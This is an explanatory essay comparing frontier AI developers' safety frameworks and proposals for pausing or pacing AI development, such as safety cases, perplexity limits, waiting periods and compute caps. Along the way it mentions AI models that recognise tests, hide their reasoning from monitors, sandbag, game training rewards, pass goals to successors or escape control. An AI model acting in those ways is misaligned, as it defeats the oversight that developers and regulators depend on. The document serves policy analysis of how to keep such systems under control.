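Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed the abilities and safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it was scaling too fast to follow the required safety procedures. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

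The second version, from October 2024, separated the abilities from the safeguards more clearly. It had one set of thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for AI research. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need stronger security. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a further requirement for such a model, an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. This was an early demand for a safety case. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions, with the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust involved in serious cases.

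The second version also had a wider exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and on Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers of its models. Outsiders can dispute a Risk Report, as METR did over the acceleration of research, but publishing one does not stop a training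 run.

Anthropic's argument against one company pausing alone in a close race is reasonable. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted this condition, it would never require more than one of them to pause. If two companies were tied for the lead, neither would have to pause, even though competition would then give them the strongest reasons to cut corners.

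### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Testers would fine-tune a model to bring out its dangerous abilities, then score it with and without safeguards. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi praised the separate thresholds for deployment and further training. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, but could keep developing it if the risk was high.

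The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two capability levels. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could create unprecedented ones. Both need adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a model at Critical needs them during development. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI defined Critical as fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done when it published the framework.

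The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be given levels, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI listed sandbagging, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy as research topics, without thresholds. The first two would directly weaken people's ability to oversee a model. A model could therefore become much harder to test without reaching any level at which the framework required OpenAI to act.

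In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that signals from upcoming models called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" (quoted by thezvi, who inferred that the main problem was misaligned models). The company also began to use a trigger that did not require a capability rating for each alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated monitors watch training and evaluation runs that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

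This rule is much more concrete than "sufficiently minimise the risk", so anyone with access to the logs could check whether staff followed it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers. Up to an hour could still pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and AI agents can do a lot in an hour. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the rule to all use of the model with tools, so an alert could stop a wider range of work.

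### What a rival's conduct may change

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

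Painter describes METR's original version of this escape clause, which let a developer continue past its threshold if it believed stopping would be worse, for instance because dangerous models were already available elsewhere. But the developer should then tell the authorities and the public that the risk had become intolerably high, and call for the state to intervene. Painter thought companies needed to spell out what that would involve.

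The main argument for such a clause is that one company's caution may achieve nothing. If criminals can already use a competitor's unprotected model, keeping a similar model from them changes little. The argument is weaker for accidents, because each model adds a danger of its own. Suppose every unprotected model has an independent 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster. Five such models would create a yearly risk of about 23%, even though each company adds at most five percentage points and could truthfully call its own contribution small.

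### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels because a test at the level would come too late. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

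In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready. The September 2025 version relies more on reviews at later stages. Before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, its governance bodies must judge the safety case for the model adequate. This version also extends the review to large internal deployments of models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind says that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

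When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* first compared the three companies' policies in 2024, all of them included conditions for halting development. Two years later, those conditions are less alike. Anthropic has made its pause depend on its lead over other developers, and OpenAI has added rules that can stop a training run within an hour.

### The Seoul commitments and the EU rule

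At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Because the thresholds are based on risk rather than ability, a very capable model with excellent safeguards could in principle pass even if a weaker one with poor safeguards did not.

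The commitments make no exception for what rivals do, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all signed them, have written such an exception into their own frameworks. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges its own compliance, and a company that breaks the commitments faces criticism but no penalty.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a stronger legal basis because it offers developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must define risk tiers in advance, based on model capabilities, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, then reassess the risk.

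The company still makes the first judgement, but the EU's AI Office can demand evidence and disagree. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to some internal deployments where a model might get around oversight. They therefore mostly don't cover models still in training, although the EU Code's rule covers development.

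| Rule | What it measures | Safeguards it demands | What stops | Who decides | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | Abilities in weapons and AI research | Security and misuse protection for each level | Training and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Emergencies; later, rivals with weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Risks assessed in Risk Reports | Protections and goals in its policy and roadmap | Possibly training, if Anthropic is well ahead | Anthropic's leaders | No significant lead |
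| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities | Enough to minimise severe harm sufficiently | Release at High, development at Critical | Leaders, advised by a safety group | Rivals with weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts | Security measures and a safety case | Release and some internal use | Internal councils | May depend on other companies |
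| Seoul, 2024 | Severe risk | Enough to stay below the company's threshold | Development and release | Each company | None for rivals |
| EU Code, 2025 | Systemic risk, in tiers | Enough to make the risk acceptable | Development, sale and use | Each company, supervised by the AI Office | Lighter assessment for models similar to safe ones |

### Coordinated pausing

Rules that one company applies to itself create the problem of rivals in the first place. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that a dangerous discovery at one developer should stop work at the others too. Their scheme has five steps:

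1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, which here means that it shows such an ability, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause related work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, the developer stops training and fine-tuning the model, delays scheduled training runs and halts work on similar models. It also stops deploying these models, restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research. A developer cannot restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

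Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary, but developers fear public criticism if they don't pause. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

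The shared auditor would help with notification, since it would know about a failure at one company and could have a contractual right to tell the others. It might also ease a problem with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. Alaga and Schuett consider this a major obstacle, and it remains one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning from September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

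In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This agreement is of limited use because the experts didn't have to say how dangerous was sufficient, and Alaga and Schuett don't say either. They want the threshold to be very high, because such a disruptive response should be rare, but also low enough to catch every dangerous model. They leave open how to balance these aims, and how similar another company's model must be before that company has to pause too.

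### Safety cases before training continues

Coordinated pausing starts when a danger is discovered, but in September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring positive evidence of safety before a training run could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a basis for deploying a system. OpenAI's proposal applies the requirement for evidence earlier, to reinforcement learning.

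In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for evidence on three layers of protection, the first of which is alignment training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that developers should clean up flawed training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since grading it could teach the model to hide what it is doing. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block further progress.

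Containment is the second layer. Developers should use models from the current training run to attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run). They should first analyse whether doing so is safe. The attacks should cover every service the model could reach, even a stored copy of the internet. Developers should also keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

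The last layer is live monitoring. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese account of the guidelines, reports that a training run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. This is better than relying on staff to pause the run, because it still works when no one responds. But staff can acknowledge an alert without resolving it, so a developer also needs a rule for what happens after an alert is acknowledged.

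The blocking threshold for test awareness is the most novel part of the guidelines. Older frameworks stop work when a model becomes too capable, whereas this threshold would stop work when people could no longer trust their tests of the model, whatever its score for hacking or biology. Developers would choose the level under the guidelines, which would be hard because awareness varies between tests. Astra's visible awareness was below 10% in simulated coding but about half in some of Apollo's scenarios, so a 20% limit would have allowed or stopped work on it depending on which tests counted.

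OpenAI also describes who should decide whether to stop a training run. According to Wallstreetcn, once the training team has written its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

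Individual vetoes make a mistaken approval less likely than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, a majority vote would stop the run 50% of the time, while individual vetoes would stop it 87.5% of the time. Reviewers at one company are not independent, however, because they read the same documents and answer to the same chief executive. The dissent report should help with the problem of shared documents, but not with that of a shared chief executive.

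A safety case can also fail after approval. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI wants developers to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. This trigger applies when an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false, even if the model has gained no new ability, so it is useful for dangers that nobody had thought to test.

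OpenAI's guidelines give internal oversight bodies, such as its board's Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check the claims. Senior leaders are accountable for the cases in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, the developer should publish its findings. No outside body can order a run to stop or fine a company that approves a poor case. The guidelines describe OpenAI's developing practice and invite comments.

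They also don't cover pretraining or deployment, although they do cover reinforcement learning. OpenAI could therefore pretrain a much more capable base model without this type of safety case, but it would need one before the next training stage. In November, OpenAI described a wider process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. A separate proposal four days later covered pretraining.

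### Shared limits based on perplexity

Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers stop training at a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone such as a method to succeed reading chains of thought. The industry would then agree on a second limit and a new milestone, and so on.

OpenAI's chief scientist did not choose the first limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that he expects new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 but is not proposing that range as the ceiling for companies to adopt. Dangerous abilities could appear before that range, so a ceiling set just short of it might not prevent them.

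Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further as models approach the limit, and expects models to become more aware of both tests and training. A developer would then be trying to prove that its oversight was adequate with less reliable tools, which is a good reason to agree on what proof is required well before anyone reaches the limit. He also wants developers to share norms for evaluating such models, and for attacking one another's safety cases, by the time they first use the models.

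Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring safeguards at successive thresholds and also limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit would change as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow, but they would keep a limit even if alignment were perfect. A company could therefore have all the required safeguards and still have to stop.

OpenAI's leaders want the safeguards test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which fits the company's situation. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes reading chains of thought as OpenAI's main bet and quotes Pachocki admitting that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Monitorability is also one of the few parts of oversight that researchers can already score, so a numerical condition is at least possible.

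But Pachocki's example and this condition aren't quite the same. A developer could build a new kind of monitor that still performs poorly on its latest model. The developer could also raise its monitorability score without a new kind of monitor, by making the model write longer explanations. For catching dangerous behaviour, the score on realistic attempts to hide it matters more than whether the method is new. Developers would have to choose those tests before training, because a company that chose them afterwards could pick the ones its model passed.

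The proposal and coordinated pausing also differ in which companies have to stop. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failure at one company can stop similar work everywhere. Under a shared perplexity limit, a company stops only when its own model reaches the limit, and companies behind it can continue until they reach it too. If the limit were 0.70 and both companies improved at the same pace, OpenAI, which has a model at 0.76, would reach it well before Microsoft, whose base model scored 0.819. OpenAI would then have to wait while its rivals caught up. The proposal would therefore put OpenAI at a disadvantage if it is ahead, and would appeal to companies behind it.

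OpenAI's leaders say that shared standards should keep cautious developers from losing out. They complain that they now make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI published its perplexity scores to help with this, but others could learn where OpenAI stood without OpenAI learning where they stood. An agreement would need someone to measure every participant's models during training. Altman, Brockman and Pachocki don't name a body to do this or propose a penalty for a company that exceeds the limit.

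*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman immediately supported Pachocki's proposal. According to HeadTopics, Microsoft's Suleyman also supported the effort. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone. As of late November, no company had adopted a common limit.

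### Blocking models whose safety has not kept up

Amodei wants the law to provide the missing authority, and during 2026 he began calling for it to apply earlier in development. In June he wanted government to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By 30 November he also wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use.

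Of these proposals, the last of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's essay is the closest to the gap rule. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises it as a law that would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. He prefers this to a limit on computing power. A qualified agency, such as the US government's CAISSI, would set the thresholds, and the essay proposes no values for them.

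The word "equivalent" needs a definition before anyone can apply the rule. If it means that safety must improve as fast as capability, the rule would keep the gap at its current size. If it means that safeguards must be adequate for the new level of capability, developers would have to close the gap before continuing. The choice of definition could therefore determine whether a developer may continue training a given model.

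Three other principles would help an agency apply the rule. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to an employee's, as in bank supervision. The remaining principle is the waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

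Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies. Anthropic's more detailed framework from June suggests which companies that might include. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds determine who must follow the rules, but not the capability level at which training would have to stop.

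thezvi supports most of this but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to get around it. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta, or for that matter Anthropic, would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has a framework written for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which shows that a company can give the authorities one document and run itself by another. He also thinks that companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised to evaluators, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. An agency that relied on those evaluators would inherit the same limits.

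Some members of Congress reject the if-then form. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, has a bill with Senator Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's rule would let a company with better safeguards continue, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would make no such exception. The ban therefore doesn't require deciding what counts as equivalent safety, though it still needs a definition of the AI it forbids.

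| Proposal | Threshold | Who verifies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Left open | Depends on the version, from nobody to a regulator | Public pressure, contract or law |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training (September 2026) | Developers set their own limits on alerts and test awareness | Senior leaders, a board committee and auditors | Effects on leaders' performance reviews |
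| Pachocki's shared limit (November 2026) | Perplexity and other measures, no ceiling chosen | Not named | None proposed |
| Altman and Brockman's principles (November 2026) | Perplexity with other tests, then monitorability, no values | Not named | None proposed |
| Amodei's fifth principle (November 2026) | For a qualified agency to set | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | A block on training or deployment, with ordinary liability for harm |

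## How early a trigger must come, and who must prove what

A safeguard that takes a year to build comes too late if capability reaches the dangerous level in six months. Company frameworks mostly state the level at which a model needs safeguards, but developers have to start building them earlier, while their models are still harmless. How much earlier depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how fast capability grows.

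### The lead-time rule

Let D be the capability at which danger begins without new safeguards. Let L be the lead time, from the moment the trigger goes off until the safeguards work, and let d be the time in which capability doubles. During the lead time, capability doubles L/d times, so the latest safe trigger is:

trigger = D / 2^(L/d)

Nobody knows the time horizon at which danger begins, but suppose it is 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. If safeguards take a year and horizons double every four months, they will double three times before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger should be set at 160/8 = 20 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, there will be about 4.1 doublings and the trigger should be set at about 9 hours.

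| Lead time | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 57 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 18 months | 34 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours | 20 minutes |

The lead time must cover testing and decisions as well as building the safeguards. Testers may not examine a model until weeks after it gains an ability, and then they need time to confirm the result and managers need time to decide. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of research speed at Anthropic. In 11 weeks, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 55%, so allowing for an assessment of that length would by itself lower the trigger from 160 hours to about 103.

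The formula depends on the growth rate during the lead time, which may be faster than past growth. Pachocki has warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If a regulator set the trigger at 20 hours and the doubling time then fell to two months, models would reach 160 hours in half a year, when the safeguards were only half built. Forecasters have already underestimated this kind of acceleration. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

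It must also be possible to tell whether a model has passed a low trigger. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. All three exceed the 9-hour trigger, two exceed the 20-hour trigger, and the highest exceeds the invented danger level.

An early trigger would be less disruptive if it were paired with a later one. The first, at 20 hours, would require the developer to start building safeguards while it continues training. The second would stop training if the safeguards weren't ready by then. If testing and deciding take two months, the second trigger could be as high as 113 hours, and a developer that finished its safeguards on time would never have to stop. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work somewhat like the first trigger. The arrangement depends on the developer obeying the second trigger after investing in the model for a year.

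### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail by going off when no response is needed (a false alarm) or by not going off before the danger arrives (a miss). Lowering the threshold makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, and only better measurement reduces both.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the harm from a miss that the response would have prevented. Acting is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

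p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, a developer should pause once the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If a needless round of extra tests is only a hundredth as bad as a needless pause, the developer should run the tests once the probability exceeds about 0.02%. M includes only the harm that the response would have prevented, so it is much smaller if a rival would go on to cause the same disaster.

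Responses that impose little burden can therefore come early, on weak evidence. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first specify the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then give companies that exceed them incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

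A disruptive response that comes too early can waste the time it gains. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that safety work achieves most during critical windows, and that nobody knows in advance when those will be. A full pause before the window opens stops progress when safety work can achieve little, and also stops people from learning when the window will open. The essay favors restrictions that regulators can adjust, such as caps that rise at a variable rate.

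In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, was divided on how soon to start aggressive pacing. Its *How to pace the US frontier* reports that the team is confident aggressive pacing should start at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some thought aggressive pacing would already be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or weakly good. All of them wanted to try moderate pacing immediately, partly because people might not agree that Automated Coder had arrived until models had passed more dangerous milestones. By November, Lifland (2026), one of the group's researchers, wrote in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should begin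 pacing as soon as possible.

### Who carries the burden of proof

A rule can require somebody to show that a model is dangerous before work stops, or require the developer to show that it is safe before work continues.

| What the evidence shows | Work stops only if someone shows danger | Work continues only if the developer shows safety |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Stop | Stop |
| The model is safe | Continue | Continue |
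| Neither | Continue | Stop |

The rules differ only when the evidence shows neither danger nor alignment, which is common with frontier models. Apollo's tests of Astra, for example, established neither.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence developers produce. If a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from not running tests that might reveal the danger. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, a lack of evidence delays its products, so it has a reason to pay for better tests and to build models that are easier to monitor. It also has a reason to choose tests its models will pass, so someone else should choose them.

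A rule can shift the burden of proof as models improve. A developer could continue below the trigger unless someone showed danger, but would have to show safety once a model passed it. This would spare developers of weak models the paperwork. But a trigger set too high would leave the burden on the regulator when evidence of danger was becoming harder to obtain.

The developer also needs to know how much proof is enough. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that outside assessors keep the existential risk from each company below 1% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42%, so a company could meet this standard without being safe in the ordinary sense. The group calls its own threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.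 It arrived at 1% by assuming, again for illustration, that AI developed at full speed would have a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly, and that the US could reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China. It adds that even the 1% limit might be extremely hard to meet because AI would be changing so fast.

### The dispute over safety-case-based pacing

Many people in the industry now favour putting the burden of proof on developers. Westover (2026) describes one popular version in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project. To deploy a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover thinks development at full speed is already unsafe, but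 he argues against this way of slowing it.

His first reason is that deployment isn't the only source of danger. He imagines a magic box that always shows correctly whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even if a company deployed only the models the box cleared, thieves could steal its algorithms, build a similar model and deploy it without checking. Supporters of safety cases can reply that a safety case may cover security too. OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence of containment before training continues, and Amodei's rule requires improvements in security as well as safety. These requirements do more to protect a finished model than a research idea, which can leak before there is any model to write a safety case for.

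Westover also argues that such a rule may stop development too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than expected. Regulators could address this by applying the lead-time rule. They could demand the safety case at 20 hours rather than 160, or have assessors estimate the risk over the coming months, as the AI Futures Project proposed in its earlier post. If the safety case covered only the current model, development could still stop too late.

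Promises to stop later are also hard to believe. Westover points out that a company that slows down now makes a real sacrifice, which gives others a reason to take it seriously, whereas a sudden pause when danger is close could leave too little time for an international agreement. Published criteria and outside auditors would make the promise more credible, but they can't replace seeing a company keep it. He also worries that the rule would discourage companies from releasing models or running tests in which a model might behave badly, such as hacking tests, so people could underestimate what the most advanced models can do. A regulator could require those tests, but could not easily make companies run them well.

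His second main reason is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Advocates of safety cases might answer that the rule would then work as intended, because a developer that can't make the case has to stop. Westover expects instead that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great commercial pressure and would approve dangerous models, so companies would continue as before with a stamp of approval.

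Astra's release gives some support to each side. Apollo declined to vouch for the model's alignment, so auditors can resist pressure to reassure. But Apollo had no power to stop OpenAI from releasing the model. An auditor with that power would come under more pressure, and nobody has yet seen how one would behave.

The lesser objections are about fairness and delay. Because safety cases are complicated and hard to standardise, regulators could favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. The AI Futures Project agrees that a limit on computing power is harder to abuse, since it applies to every frontier company equally and a violation is easier to prove. Westover also thinks that a company unable to satisfy its auditors might pause for too long, which would delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first. He predicts the opposite problem too, that auditors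 would approve too much, but both could happen if some were strict and others weak.

The AI Futures Project made the best arguments for safety cases in its own earlier post, where it called limits on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal regulatory regime. A fixed limit on research computing power adds time mostly while models are relatively weak, but the group, like Carlsmith, thinks a slowdown achieves more later, when the danger is also greater. A risk limit slows a company most when its risk is highest and lets it continue when its safety case is good.

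Safety cases also encourage measures more targeted than slowing down. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the most useful response is to stop using that model until the company has good protections. To keep its assessed risk low, a company might also spend more on monitoring, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. A company under a compute limit has no such incentive, since its allowance is the same whether its model is safe or dangerous.

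The earlier post accepted several of the weaknesses that Westover later stressed, including theft, pressure on assessors and government abuse. It recommended starting with simpler limits and adding risk limits after more preparation. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether risk assessment is ready now, and on that Westover has the better case. His preferred stopgaps are a six-month wait before new models can help with AI research, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for that research, or a limit on the computing power it uses. But a simple limit doesn't help a regulator decide what to do about a particular dangerous model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the same group, supports giving government the power to block such a model, even though this would involve contested judgements, because the alternative is to trust companies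 to weigh the risks of their own work.

### Waiting periods

Simpler rules like these can apply without measuring the gap. Amodei's waiting period controls when a company may use a new model for AI research, however safe or dangerous the model seems. He wants it to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, and the successor builds the next model, with no human intervention or understanding. AI companies have used models for years for more routine work, such as writing code to filter data, and he is looking for a way to distinguish that work from full recursive self-improvement.

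In the passage Lifland quotes, the wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could later extend it well beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. A company that improved its model in many small steps might argue that none of them was significant. Anthropic's own 14-day version covers each model that advances the frontier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that this version exempts alignment, security and safety research, and that Anthropic decides what separates such research from capability research. Amodei has said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

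Research continues during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by a factor that doubles every six months. With a 60-day wait, researchers always use a model about two months older than the best one, so they work at roughly 79% of the speed they otherwise could. Slower research also delays the next model, which then has its own wait, so the total delay can exceed 60 days.

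Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait Amodei offers hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because the older model keeps working during each wait.

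The AI Futures Project sees advantages in a wait, though it suggested nine months. The public would probably get each new model before the developer's own research teams could use it, which reverses the present order. The wait would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. The rule would slow progress most if AI was greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that AI will do so might accept the rule because they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

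### Limits on computing power for AI research

A research compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that starts by spending 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers, some of whose data is also used for training. Under the cap, the share for capabilities falls to about 20% and the share for customers rises to 51%, so the company could still earn money from its chips.

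Their proposal depends on records that outsiders can check. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the computing done on different types of chip to a common unit, and classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. Capability research would include training more capable models, running experiments, generating data and using AI to help with any of these. An auditor would verify the totals. The company might publish them every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research.

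The classification is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, and admit they can't define it precisely. A company might also hide chips from the auditor or have outsiders do the research. The proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) estimates that, with stronger auditing, errors could stay around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% for capability research could be using 21%.

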